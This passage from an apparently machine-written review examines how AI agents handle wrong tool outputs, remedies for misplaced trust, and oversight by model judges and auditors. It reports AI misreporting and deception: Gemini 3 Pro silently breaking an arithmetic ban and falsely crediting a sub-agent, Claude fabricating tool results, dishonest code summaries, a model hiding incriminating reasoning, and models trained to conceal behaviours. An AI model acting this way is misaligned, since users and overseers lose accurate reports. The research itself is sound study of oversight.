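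Kraishan had similar difficulty separating agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that noticed one and explained it away. A human coder and a language model agreed only moderately on the labels (a kappa of 0.47), and 19 of their 32 disagreements were over this distinction. Kraishan then kept only the simpler question of whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, on which agreement was better (0.69).

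An agent can also mention the correct value without accepting it. It may work out a logarithm, see that the executor returned a different value, and decide that its own working is wrong. This decision can be sensible under the odds rule, but the rule only determines which number to give. The agent can still tell the user about the other one.

### Few warnings, more tool calls

Across all 14 models, Yang and colleagues found a warning in 4.2% of final answers that repeated a wrong search result or a wrong computed number (1,085 of 25,659). Muse Glimmer 30B gave two thirds of these warnings, and warned in 53.3% of its search answers. Without Muse, the rate was 1.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave more than half of the remaining warnings, and without either model the rate was 0.7%. GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-OSS-120B gave no warnings in 2,829 executor runs.

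These figures include runs in which the agent noticed nothing, so they don't measure concealment. The required format may have discouraged warnings a little, since agents had to end with a short answer on its own line, but they could write anything above it.

Reporting every disagreement also has a drawback. In the earlier example, where the odds favour the calculator by 111 to 1, nearly all of the agent's warnings would be false alarms, and the user would soon stop reading them. The agent is less justified in staying silent when it has looked into a conflict and failed to resolve it.

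Yang and colleagues found that agents often made more tool calls on average when the results had been altered to be wrong than when they were correct. Nearly every model did so with the executor. These counts don't depend on what a model wrote about its reasoning or on how anyone interpreted it. But an agent may search again because the first results were unhelpful, without suspecting that they were false. Rerunning the same calculation didn't help, because the executor repeated its error.

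### What a probe can read

Yang and colleagues also looked for the conflict inside three models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes used activity from just after the executor's first result, before the model resumed writing, to classify that result as correct or altered. The researchers included only runs in which the model went on to accept the result, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the model was about to reject it.

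They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen altered result as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 31B. They tested each probe on problems that were not in its training data, so it could not have memorised the answers.

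The probe learned from examples that the experimenters had labelled, and it found whichever pattern best separated the two groups. The later layers that produce the model's answer may not respond to that pattern at all, just as a child's hand doesn't use the information that lets a radiologist estimate the child's age from an X-ray. The probe therefore doesn't show that the models knew the results were wrong and used them anyway.

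The scores are also suspiciously high. Qwen3-30B solved only 65.6% of these problems without the executor, so a probe that relied on the model's knowledge of the right answer should have struggled with many of the others. The probe may have detected something about how the altered numbers look. For example, 12.345 + 6.789 is 19.134, and multiplying that by 1.07 gives 20.47338. A sum of two numbers with three decimal places can't have five, so unless the software trimmed the altered numbers to match, the probe could have identified many of them by their extra digits. The model might have had the same clue, which it could use without knowing the right answer.

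An attribution graph estimates which activity in a network contributed to an output. A probe only finds information that can be read from the network's activity, and the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, experimenters have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes. Yang and colleagues tried this and got mixed results.

### Right answers that leave the fault unreported

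Agents also often fail to report a tool's error when they recover from it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, started with runs in which agents had correctly answered questions that require several linked facts. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on with a faulty one, then let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of fault.

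Of the judged runs, 87.5% still ended with the right answer, and 54.8% did so without the agent explicitly acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both percentages refer to the same set of runs, about 63% of the recoveries lacked this acknowledgment. The choice of model mattered most. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually missed evidence that was wrong but well written.

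A silent recovery doesn't mean the agent hid anything. A later search may have supplied the right fact, or the model may have remembered it, since it had already answered all of these questions correctly. The agent could have moved from the wrong fact to the right one without comparing them. Whether or not the agent noticed the conflict, the user gets a correct answer and no hint that a tool failed.

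### The dispute over Gemini 3

In another case, the model's reasoning seems to describe hiding a tool failure before the model hid it. Gemini 3 Pro was running a currency-converter agent from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle, Google's data-science site. The agent had to look up a fee and an exchange rate, then pass the calculation to a sub-agent. Its instructions strictly prohibited it from doing any arithmetic itself and required it to stop and explain if a tool reported an error. The sub-agent was supposed to return a number, but it returned either program code or a message that it had finished.

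Gemini gave the user a final amount anyway in 16 of 20 such runs. In one run, it deducted a $12.50 fee from $1,250 and converted the rest into 103,430.25 rupees, the correct amount. None of its answers that broke the rule mentioned a problem, and some attributed the figures to the sub-agent. According to summaries of its reasoning, in some runs the model noted the rule, considered admitting that the tool had failed, and then did the calculation silently. Other models also broke the rule under the same instructions. Of 102 answers containing a forbidden final amount, only two included any warning.

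The experimenters called this a mild form of scheming, which in AI research means knowingly and covertly pursuing something the developer doesn't want. A critic replied that the model was more likely confused. The instructions told the agent to have the sub-agent generate Python code, so a reply containing code could count as the tool working. The instructions were also vague about when to stop. When the critic repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model broke the rule in every run with the original instructions. It broke the rule in no runs when clearer instructions told it to stop and tell the user if any tool seemed not to be working.

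The experimenters replied that the ban on arithmetic had never been ambiguous, and that the critic had written the clearer instructions knowing exactly what had gone wrong, an advantage developers rarely have. In the experimenters' own tests, a plain instruction to stop and explain if any tool failed also eliminated the behaviour when the sub-agent returned only a message, but not when it returned code.

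The critic's test is good evidence that unclear instructions triggered the workaround, but unclear instructions don't explain the false credit. An agent that believed it was allowed to do the sum could have said it had done so, and the claim that the sub-agent supplied the figure is false however the instructions are read. The quoted reasoning is weaker evidence of intent, because the experimenters chose passages without counting how often such reasoning occurred and had only summaries of it. If those summaries are accurate, Gemini noticed the problem before it answered, whereas the signs in Claude's network appeared after the false statement.

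### Reports on later models

Anthropic's later models appear to be more open about flaws in their own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes honesty in agent tasks as "markedly improved" and reports that the model is much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to the system card for the models that followed, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, it described the overall level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, including deception, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

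A dishonest code summary can hide a known bug without mentioning a tool, so it is a different problem from misquoting a tool result, and progress on one may not carry over to the other. For example, if a model writes 491 because an earlier calculation outweighs the tool's output, teaching it to admit to bugs may not stop it from misquoting the tool.

Users have also complained that Opus 4.8 made up tool results. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent web page, collects reports in which the model described the output of commands that had never run or had been cancelled. According to one complaint, the model invented both tool output and an instruction from the user after part of a batch of simultaneous calls was cancelled. These reports show that the failure happens, but not how often, because they don't include a count of ordinary runs.

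OpenAI found a behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking that it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and classifies as deceptive. It later tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for the same behaviour. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in this newer model doesn't establish that it is reliable across settings.

OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If researchers repeated Yang's analysis on a model like Astra, they might find fewer mentions of conflicts even if the model detected just as many conflicts.

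## Ways to make reliance match reliability

A remedy for misplaced trust should make an agent accept fewer wrong returns without making it reject more correct ones. Many remedies do some of both, and whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a share q of its returns is wrong. A remedy lowers the adoption rate by g, and lowers accuracy on correct returns by c. If every wrong return the agent stops adopting becomes a right answer, which is a generous assumption, the remedy does net good when

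qg > (1 − q)c, or q > c / (c + g)

Suppose a remedy stops an agent from adopting 5 of every 100 wrong tool outputs, but also makes it lose 3 right answers for every 100 correct outputs. The remedy is worthwhile only if more than 37.5% of outputs are wrong.

### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" told the agent to check the return against its own knowledge and the constraints of the task. "Verify" told it to make one substantially different check, such as a new query or another method of calculation, if the return conflicted with what it knew. "Disclose" told it to give the user the competing claims and the basis for each. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, in accuracy when returns were correct and in how often agents adopted plausible wrong returns.

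| Instruction | Search: accuracy | Search: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Executor: accuracy | Executor: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −3.3 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −9.8 | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| Verify | −0.1 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −4.0 | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Disclose | −0.9 | −2.9 | −1.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.6 |

On these figures, "compare" would be worthwhile for search only if more than 38% of searches returned a wrong answer, and for the sub-agent only if more than 31% of its answers were wrong. The loss in search came almost entirely from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. The planted wrong answer reached it in only 204 of 418 runs, compared with 381 under "verify", so it may have been searching less and answering from memory.

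The comparison helped most where a model had something to compare with. It cut adoption from 72.6% to 60.0% on questions whose answers never change, but only from 80.3% to 76.0% on those whose answers change quickly. For novels, adoption of false claims dropped from 33.0% to 11.4%, but the share of correct claims that reached the final summary also dropped, from 60.0% to 49.5%.

"Verify" had almost no downside, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. Their experiment may understate its value because independent checks were hard to get. The sub-agent's reports came from storage, the executor repeated its error, and the software also inserted the same wrong answer into later searches. An agent with a reliable second source should do better.

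It is still unclear whether "verify" would help with a tool that rarely fails. If an executor is silently wrong once in 1,000 runs, a 9.8-point drop in adoption of wrong returns raises overall accuracy by about 0.01 points. The 95% interval for the instruction's effect on correct returns runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.3, and a 0.2-point loss would be about twenty times as large as that benefit.

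The best wording also depends on the model. "Verify" cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of wrong computed numbers from 60.4% to 31.3%, while "compare" cut it only to 53.3%. For GPT-5.4 mini, "compare" worked better, cutting adoption from 48.8% to 23.7%, while "verify" cut it only to 41.3%. Kraishan's brief instruction to check each result had no detectable effect.

Some of the improvement in search may not come from the instructions. GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate fell by 11 to 14 points under all three instructions, but it also differed by 12.6 points between two sets of runs with no intervention. The model adopted 81.4% of wrong answers in the main runs and 68.8% in the separate runs used as a baseline for the training experiments. Without this model, the average effect of "verify" on search is 2.5 points.

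Adoption is a poor measure of whether agents follow the "disclose" instruction. An agent that gives the tool's wrong number but says its own working disagrees has followed the instruction, yet it still counts as adopting the tool's output.

### Reliability labels

A search provider could label each result with its source or an estimate of its reliability. Yang and colleagues added such labels to altered search results and told the agents to consider the labels. Each label gave a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) or a reliability estimate, either as a number (0.10, 0.50 or 0.95) or as low or high.

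Agents adopted 71.5% of the wrong answers labelled 0.10, only slightly less than the 73.7% they adopted with a label of 0.95 and the 75.4% with no label. If 0.10 means that a result is right one time in ten, the agents trusted these results far too much. The six models answered about 53% of the questions correctly without search, so when exactly one of the two answers is right, the odds rule implies that the model's own is about 10 times as likely to be the right one.

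This is partly excusable because the number came with no explanation of what it measured, and because several results could support the same wrong answer, which independent sources rarely do by chance.

The label "low" reduced adoption by 4.0 points on matched questions, more than any number did. Adoption was 4.4 points higher with "high" than with "low", so the agents paid some attention to what the labels said. But they adopted wrong answers at nearly the same rate whether the answers were labelled Reuters (72.2%) or Reddit (72.0%). When the prompt didn't tell agents to consider the labels, no label had a detectable effect on average.

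These tests used only altered results, so they did not measure whether agents still accept correct ones, which a remedy must also ensure. A provider that labels millions of pages will label some correct results "low", which could lead an agent to reject them.

### Training and steering

Another approach is to change the model itself. Yang and colleagues trained three models with several common methods, using examples from web search.

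- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to reproduce example runs. One version used 194 successful runs with correct search results. A "recovery" version added 64 in which the agent had resisted a wrong result.
- **Direct preference optimisation** uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here, the preferred response resisted a wrong result and the other adopted it.
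- **Group relative policy optimisation**, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces answers that score above the group's average. The score was for a correct answer, whether the search results were sound or altered.

The table gives the change in accuracy with correct results, followed by the change in adoption of wrong ones, in percentage points.

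| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
| Supervised with recovery | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
| Preference | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| Reinforcement | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and the drop in two of them could be due to chance. Supervised training made GPT-OSS-20B worse in both respects. The example runs all came from Qwen3-30B, so imitating another model's style may partly explain why it got worse.

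Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to the smaller model's own answers, did even worse. It reduced Gemma 4 12B's accuracy when given correct results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and slightly increased adoption.

The main methods used only a few hundred training examples or questions, so larger training sets might work better. But the only sign that a fluent page is false may be that it contradicts what the model has already learned. Training with many false pages could also lead a model to treat search engines as much less reliable than they are.

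Activation steering changes a model's internal activity as it writes, without changing its trained weights. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activity after wrong executor outputs and after correct ones, then added a multiple of that difference while the model worked on 100 new problems. At low strength, steering lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with wrong outputs from 23% to 29%, while the model still answered every problem correctly when given correct outputs. At four times that strength, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with correct outputs also fell, to 10%.

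In Gemma 4 31B, the same gentle push lowered adoption from 28% to 25%, but it also lowered accuracy when the tool's output was wrong from 17% to 7%. Pushing twice as hard in the opposite direction raised accuracy to 36% and left adoption almost unchanged. The added pattern therefore doesn't simply control how suspicious the model is, and an agent that stops repeating the tool's wrong number may just give a different wrong number.

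### Confidence in the code

Xu and colleagues designed Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration for the opposite error, in which a mathematics model ignores a correct output from its own code. The method needs no training.

1. Software watches the model's text and pauses it when a marker shows that the model has called the interpreter.
2. For each token of the code, the software takes the highest probability the model gave to any token at that position.
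3. It combines these probabilities into one score, their geometric mean: C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).
4. It compares the score with a threshold, set at 0.96 in the main experiments.
5. It adds a sentence to the model's reasoning, in the first person as if the model had written it. If the score reaches the threshold, the sentence ends "i should believe the code execution result". Otherwise it begins "I have no confidence in the code above" and suggests improving the code or changing the reasoning.

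Suppose a model writes print(47*86) as six tokens, with top probabilities of 0.99, 1.00, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 1.00. Their product is about 0.932, and the score is its sixth root, 0.988, so the software prompts the model to believe the output. If the top probability for 86 were 0.60 instead of 0.97, the score would be 0.912, and the software would prompt the model to rethink.

One doubtful token lowers the score much less in a longer program. With 100 tokens, 99 of them certain and one at 0.60, the score is 0.995. It would take eight such tokens to bring the score below 0.96, even though a single wrong operator can make a calculation's result wrong.

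The method nevertheless improved all eight models tested, raising their average accuracy over five equally weighted collections of problems by 4.1 to 7.5 points. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. Much of the improvement came from one collection, Minerva. SimpleTIR-7B, for example, rose from 30.1% to 46.7% on Minerva, which accounts for two thirds of its average gain of 5.0 points, but only from 82.1% to 83.2% on MATH-500. In the four models for which Xu and colleagues measured the amount of text generated, the method also reduced it by 5% to 11%.

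Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models accepted more wrong outputs while rejecting fewer correct ones. The results for other thresholds are more informative. With a very low threshold, the software always prompts the model to trust the code, and with a very high one, it always prompts the model to rethink. Both did worse than thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98, so choosing the prompt case by case had a benefit that always giving the same prompt did not.

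The score estimates whether the model wrote the right program, which is the usual weak point when the interpreter works. The software computes the score from the code alone, so it contains no information about the interpreter. With Yang's corrupted executor, a model that wrote good code with high confidence would be instructed to believe a false number. The same happens when a model confidently misreads the question. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, and Xu and colleagues tested it only with code interpreters, not with search engines.

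### Checking the return

Outcome monitors, which Panthi and Abdelfattah introduced in August 2026, check what tools return. The software can learn rules from fault-free runs and take them from public descriptions of a tool's format. A rule might require the flight number in a result to match the one in the request. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor keeps the result and attaches a note, which the agent can ignore. When a weather tool returned text where a whole number belonged, the note named the field, gave the expected and observed types, and listed the original tool and an alternative that the agent could use to recover.

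On 80 difficult tasks with silent faults, the notes raised the number of completed runs across four models from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%). Among matched pairs of runs, 62 succeeded only with the monitor and 7 only without it. A model from a third developer completed 20 of 80 tasks, up from 5.

The warning itself seems to have contributed little. A follow-up experiment added a generic caution to every tool result, either with or without the list of recovery tools. Agents completed 30 of 114 runs with the caution alone, compared with 29 with no caution and 43 with both the caution and the list. In an earlier comparison, naming the exact fault worked no better than a general warning when both came with the list.

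This fits the finding that agents often doubt a result and use it anyway, since an agent that sees no alternative can't easily act on its doubt. It also suggests that some prompts that tell agents to be careful fail because they don't name another source.

The monitor is less useful when the fault doesn't stop the agent. In a simulated shop, it raised completion from 6 of 50 tasks to 20 when an order had an impossible status. When the prices on an order didn't add up, the agent completed 35 of 50 tasks both with and without the monitor's notes, because the notes rescued nine runs and harmed nine others. When there was no fault, the agent completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the notes, which rescued five runs and harmed five.

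Panthi and Abdelfattah's central estimates show no net harm from the monitor at any fault rate. But given the uncertainty in both sets of results, they calculate that in an unfavourable case the monitor would do more good than harm only if faults affected more than about 32% of tasks.

Detection is also much weaker for faults the rules don't anticipate. The monitor caught about 80% of silent faults in the earlier audit, but only about 46% of a set that another author wrote from reports of real incidents without seeing the rules. In that set, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as numbers and categories, and 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. A search result that names the previous German chancellor breaks no rule about format, so the monitor would probably miss it.

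The same software flagged 0.80% of about 53,000 recorded responses from public tools. Some of the flagged responses were marked as successful but contained error messages. This figure doesn't estimate how often tools fail silently, because nobody checked every flag and the software misses many faults.

### Rescues and harms from the same step

When an agent or its harness flags a tool output as suspect, the obvious response is to call the tool again. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, measured how this affects individual runs. An agent built on Qwen3-14B carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At a chosen moment, the harness showed the agent either the current observation or one from two actions earlier. The researchers then continued the run twice from that point, once with a "refresh" that observed the surroundings again and once without.

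| Observation | Rescued by the refresh | Harmed by the refresh | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | 106 |
| Out of date | 17 | 10 | 106 |

With an out-of-date observation, the average improvement was 6.6 points, even though ten runs failed that would have succeeded if left alone. The harm to runs with correct observations shows that an unnecessary check can do more than take up time. In a second set of 100 tasks, the average effects were smaller, at zero with correct observations and 4.0 points with out-of-date ones.

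The new information wasn't the only thing that helped. In another set of tasks, refreshing an out-of-date observation after the agent had taken four more actions rescued ten runs. Repeating the observation but hiding the result from the agent rescued eight of those ten. An interruption may help an agent that is stuck, or any change to the text may change the course of a borderline run. Telling the agent to replan without looking again gained only 1.5 points in these tasks, and it lost 14.9 points when the observation was correct.

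Xiao and colleagues then trained a small program to decide when to refresh. It estimates the chance that the observation is wrong, and the chances of success with and without a refresh. It refreshes only if an error and a failure are both likely enough and the expected benefit is more than twice the expected harm. Over 300 new runs, it raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. A simpler program that only looked for suspicious observations, and refreshed about as often, reached 72.33%. The difference between the two programs could be due to chance.

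The selective program never intervened in the 75 runs with correct observations, but 75 runs can't rule out an intervention rate of up to about 4%. Three quarters of the test runs had a faulty observation, so the overall gain would be much smaller in ordinary use.

### Letting software copy the value

With all of these remedies, the model still writes the answer, so it can still write a number the tool never returned. A developer can prevent this by having software deliver the value instead. In *Langchain create_agent with tools parameter*, mthekid asked how to stop an agent built with the LangChain library from calling the model again after a tool had run. A reply suggested the "return_direct" option, which sends the tool's output to the user without another call to the model.

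A less drastic method lets the model write the sentence and leave a gap for the value. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), models wrote references to fields in a table, and software replaced them with the values. For a basketball report, a model might write a reference to the visiting team's city, and the software would insert "Portland". More than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. On biographies of scientists, some with altered facts that contradicted what the model had probably learned, the method was only about as faithful to the supplied data as ordinary writing, perhaps because the model could still write a remembered fact as plain text.

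*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) uses the software that displays an answer to check the model's numbers. The model tags each number with the record it came from, and the software compares the two under a stated rule, such as exact equality or rounding to one decimal place. If a record puts growth in the Philippines at 5.7%, the software marks a tagged 5.7 as verified. Numbers that are untagged or fail the check appear without the mark. The model can't forge the mark by writing "verified", because the software ignores such text.

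Solatorio notes that the mark doesn't establish that the data are true or the reasoning sound. It also can't show that the sentence describes the number correctly, since the figure for one year could pass the check in a sentence about another year.

Copying the output at the end doesn't help if the model worked out the answer itself and wrote a program that just prints it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) addresses this by hiding the values from the model at the start. In its scheduling problems, names such as "Person1" and "T1" replaced every person and time, and the program received the real values only when it ran. This nearly eliminated the models' habit of solving the problem themselves, without reducing accuracy. The method suits problems whose structure can be separated from their values, and a model can still guess using the names, for example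 by deciding to meet Person2 first.

For the calculator and 47 × 86, copying the return into the answer removes some errors and leaves others.

| Error | Effect of copying the return |
|---|---|
| The calculator returns 4,042 and the model answers 3,942 | Prevented |
| The model attributes its own 3,942 to the calculator | Prevented in the copied field |
| The model enters 47 × 68 | The user receives 3,196 |
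| The calculator is broken and returns 3,942 | The user receives 3,942, even if the model knows better |
| The model puts 4,042 in a sentence about a different sum | Not prevented |

An agent that always copies the tool's output adopts every wrong one. Under the odds rule, copying is worthwhile only if the tool is more accurate than the agent.

A developer can keep the benefit without forcing the agent to accept the tool's value. Software can copy the tool's output into one field while the model writes its own answer in another. In Anthropic's case, the user would have seen 492 from the tool and 491 from the model.

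## What this means for oversight that depends on tool use

Oversight of agents relies on tools in three main ways. An agent may check its own work with a test or a search, a second model may use tools to judge the agent's work, or a person may rely on the agent's account of what its tools returned. Each can fail differently, and each type of failure requires a different record to detect.

### An agent checks its own work

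Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong and a verifier flags 95% of those. The agent heeds 80% of the flags, which here means that it corrects the output. In 1,000 outputs:

- 100 are wrong, of which the verifier flags 95 and misses 5.
- The agent heeds 76 of the 95 flags and ignores 19.
- The 5 misses and the 19 ignored flags leave 24 wrong outputs, or 2.4%.

If the agent heeded every flag, only the 5 misses would remain, or 0.5%. In general, if w is the share of wrong outputs, d the share of those that the verifier flags and h the share of flags the agent heeds, the share that stays wrong is

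w(1 − dh)

Even a perfect verifier would leave an error rate of 2.0% if the agent heeded only 80% of its flags. Keeping the verifier that catches 95% of errors and raising the share of flags the agent heeds to 95% would leave an error rate of about 1.0%.

The formula assumes that the agent ignores flags at random. If the verifier also flags 5% of the 900 correct outputs, it raises 45 false alarms, about a third of its 140 flags. An agent that heeded 80% of the flags would ignore 28, and if those were all false alarms, the only errors left would be the 5 that the verifier missed. An overseer therefore needs to know which flags the agent ignored as well as how many. Storing each raw verdict with the agent's next action and the final output would provide this information. The overseer could then also check whether the agent had grounds for dismissing a verdict. The coding agents that blamed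 failing tests on older faults seldom did.

An agent that writes its own program to check solutions can also misjudge how good the program is. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 such programs that imposed conditions the task didn't justify. The agents had tested eight of them only on solutions that already met those conditions. One program, for a repair to the web framework Django, wrongly limited where a solution could make changes. The agent's test solution happened to stay within the limit, so it passed, as would any number of similar solutions. To find this fault, a reviewer needs the list of cases the agent tested.

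### Whether tools improve a second model's verdicts

Developers often use one language model to judge another's work because agents produce far more than people can read. Without tools, the judge has only the text it is given. Two studies compared the same judge with and without the ability to look things up.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had judges decide whether agents had succeeded in 516 recorded runs of 155 tasks, such as web research, database changes and edits to office documents. Judges with tools could search the web or inspect the files, database or screen the agent left behind. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) had older GPT models pick the better of two answers, with and without web search and code execution. In the table, the scores for agents' runs are F1 scores, which combine the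 share of a judge's "success" verdicts that are right with the share of real successes it finds. The other scores are percentages of correct choices.

| Judge | Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Agents' runs | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agents' runs | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | Long factual answers | 63 | 81 |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | Long factual answers | 78 | 80 |
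| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | Competition programming | 38 | 72 |

The tools helped in every row, but the F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that called every run a success would score about 67 if half the runs were successes. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75.1 without tools, which is higher than GPT-5 mini's score with them.

The programming result suggests why tools can help so much. GPT-4 had written all the wrong programs, and judges without tools preferred those programs more than half the time, possibly because of their style. Running the code gave the judge evidence that didn't depend on style. For factual answers, a more detailed prompt helped nearly as much as web search. On difficult maths problems, the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every version with tools. On easy programming tasks, where judges were already right over 97% of the time, tools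 lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.

More reasoning did not reliably help judges that had tools. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Giving DeepSeek more rounds of tool use did help, as one would expect if the judge lacked evidence.

### Whether judges follow their own evidence

A better average score doesn't show that a judge uses what its tools return. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judged a finished run three times, then three more times with a short note in its instructions stating, without evidence, that an earlier reviewer had reached the opposite verdict. Where the judge had been right, the note was false, yet it overturned up to 40% of these verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

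In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 records were there and met the requirements, and passed the run. When it was also given the expert's note, it made much the same queries and again found that the migration had worked, but it failed the run and wrote that it deferred to the expert. Brown and colleagues had three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, classify the judges' reversals. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's, the judge was classified as reaching the right conclusion and then giving the opposite verdict. The two open-weight judges more often cut their checks short or invented a reason.

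The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they had investigated for longer. Harder cases may take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't show that investigating made the judges worse. It is still evidence against the idea that telling a judge to investigate more would solve the problem.

A one-line warning that earlier verdicts might be unreliable cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the note was right whenever Sonnet's first verdict was wrong, and the warning also cut the share of those errors that Sonnet corrected, from 30% to 12%. Given a 13-point drop in harmful reversals and an 18-point drop in corrections, the warning does more good than harm only when the judge is right in more than about 58% of its disagreements with the note. As with a calculator, whether the judge should resist depends on which source is more often right. Brown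 and colleagues also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note it had to counter, so it might work less well elsewhere.

Judges may also set evidence aside because it contradicts what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. The judges had no tools. When the researchers replaced the references with unrelated wrong ones, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance. It often rejected candidates that plainly matched the new reference. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, so newer judges may largely have overcome this problem. A judge's accuracy hardly changed when the replacement agreed with what the judge already believed. An overseer faces a similar conflict when it looks up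 a fact that has changed since its training, except that the reference is then correct.

Auditing agents have the same trouble with more specialised tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and not to admit to them. An auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. Adding a single tool changed this to between 22.3% and 58.0%, depending on the tool.

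Some tools that produced good evidence by themselves didn't help the auditor much. One tool let the auditor have the model continue raw text outside the chat format, but the auditor never called it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When a second model wrote the prompts for the same technique and returned all the results, the auditor got its best score. The auditor relied too heavily on summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program. After reading them, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and its success rate fell to 30.9%. In other runs, it misread sound evidence. When the summaries for one model described enthusiasm that grew over a conversation, the auditor wrongly concluded that the model was sycophantic.

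Keeping the overseer's own tool log with its verdict lets reviewers check for all of these failures. In the database case, a reviewer who compared the two would have found that the overseer gave a failing grade even though its log showed 200 correct records.

### Two approvals from one check

An overseer that always repeats what its tool returns passes that comparison. Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, using a test that catches 95 of the wrong ones and passes every correct one. The table compares three ways of using the test.

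| Overseer | Agreement with the test | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the test's verdict | 100% | 5 |
| Departs from it on a random 2% of outputs | 98% | 6.8 |
| Rejects 3 of the 5 wrong outputs that the test passed | 99.7% | 2 |

The first overseer approves the same wrong outputs as the test alone would. If the agent has already run that test and fixed everything it flagged, the overseer removes no further errors, although the file now contains two approvals. The second overseer does worse than the test alone because the few times it departs from the test, it does so at random. It also rejects 18 correct outputs. The agents that copied a graph network's labels about 98% of the time could have been like any of the three overseers, since the agreement rate doesn't distinguish them.

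The important quantity is the share of the test's mistakes that the overseer catches. If a share w of outputs are wrong, the test misses a share m of those, and the overseer rejects a share r of the misses, then the share of all outputs that are wrong and go uncaught is w × m × (1 − r). An overseer that only repeats the test's verdict has r = 0, however capable the model is.

A second model needs its own evidence to raise r. In *DeepFact* (2026), agents checked factual claims separately, and each then reviewed another's verdict alongside its own. In every pairing, the reviewed verdicts were more accurate than those of the agent under review. It made little difference whether the stronger agent reviewed the weaker or the reverse, which suggests that the gain came more from combining two sets of evidence than from the reviewer's skill.

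A developer can also restrict an overseer to decisions that rest on evidence it can test independently. *AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of a supercomputing centre, first sorts failures by fixed rules. A judge with search tools may then change the result only where the decision rests on such evidence. People still approve every reply to a user, every change to the knowledge base and every repair.

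### A person relies on the agent's account

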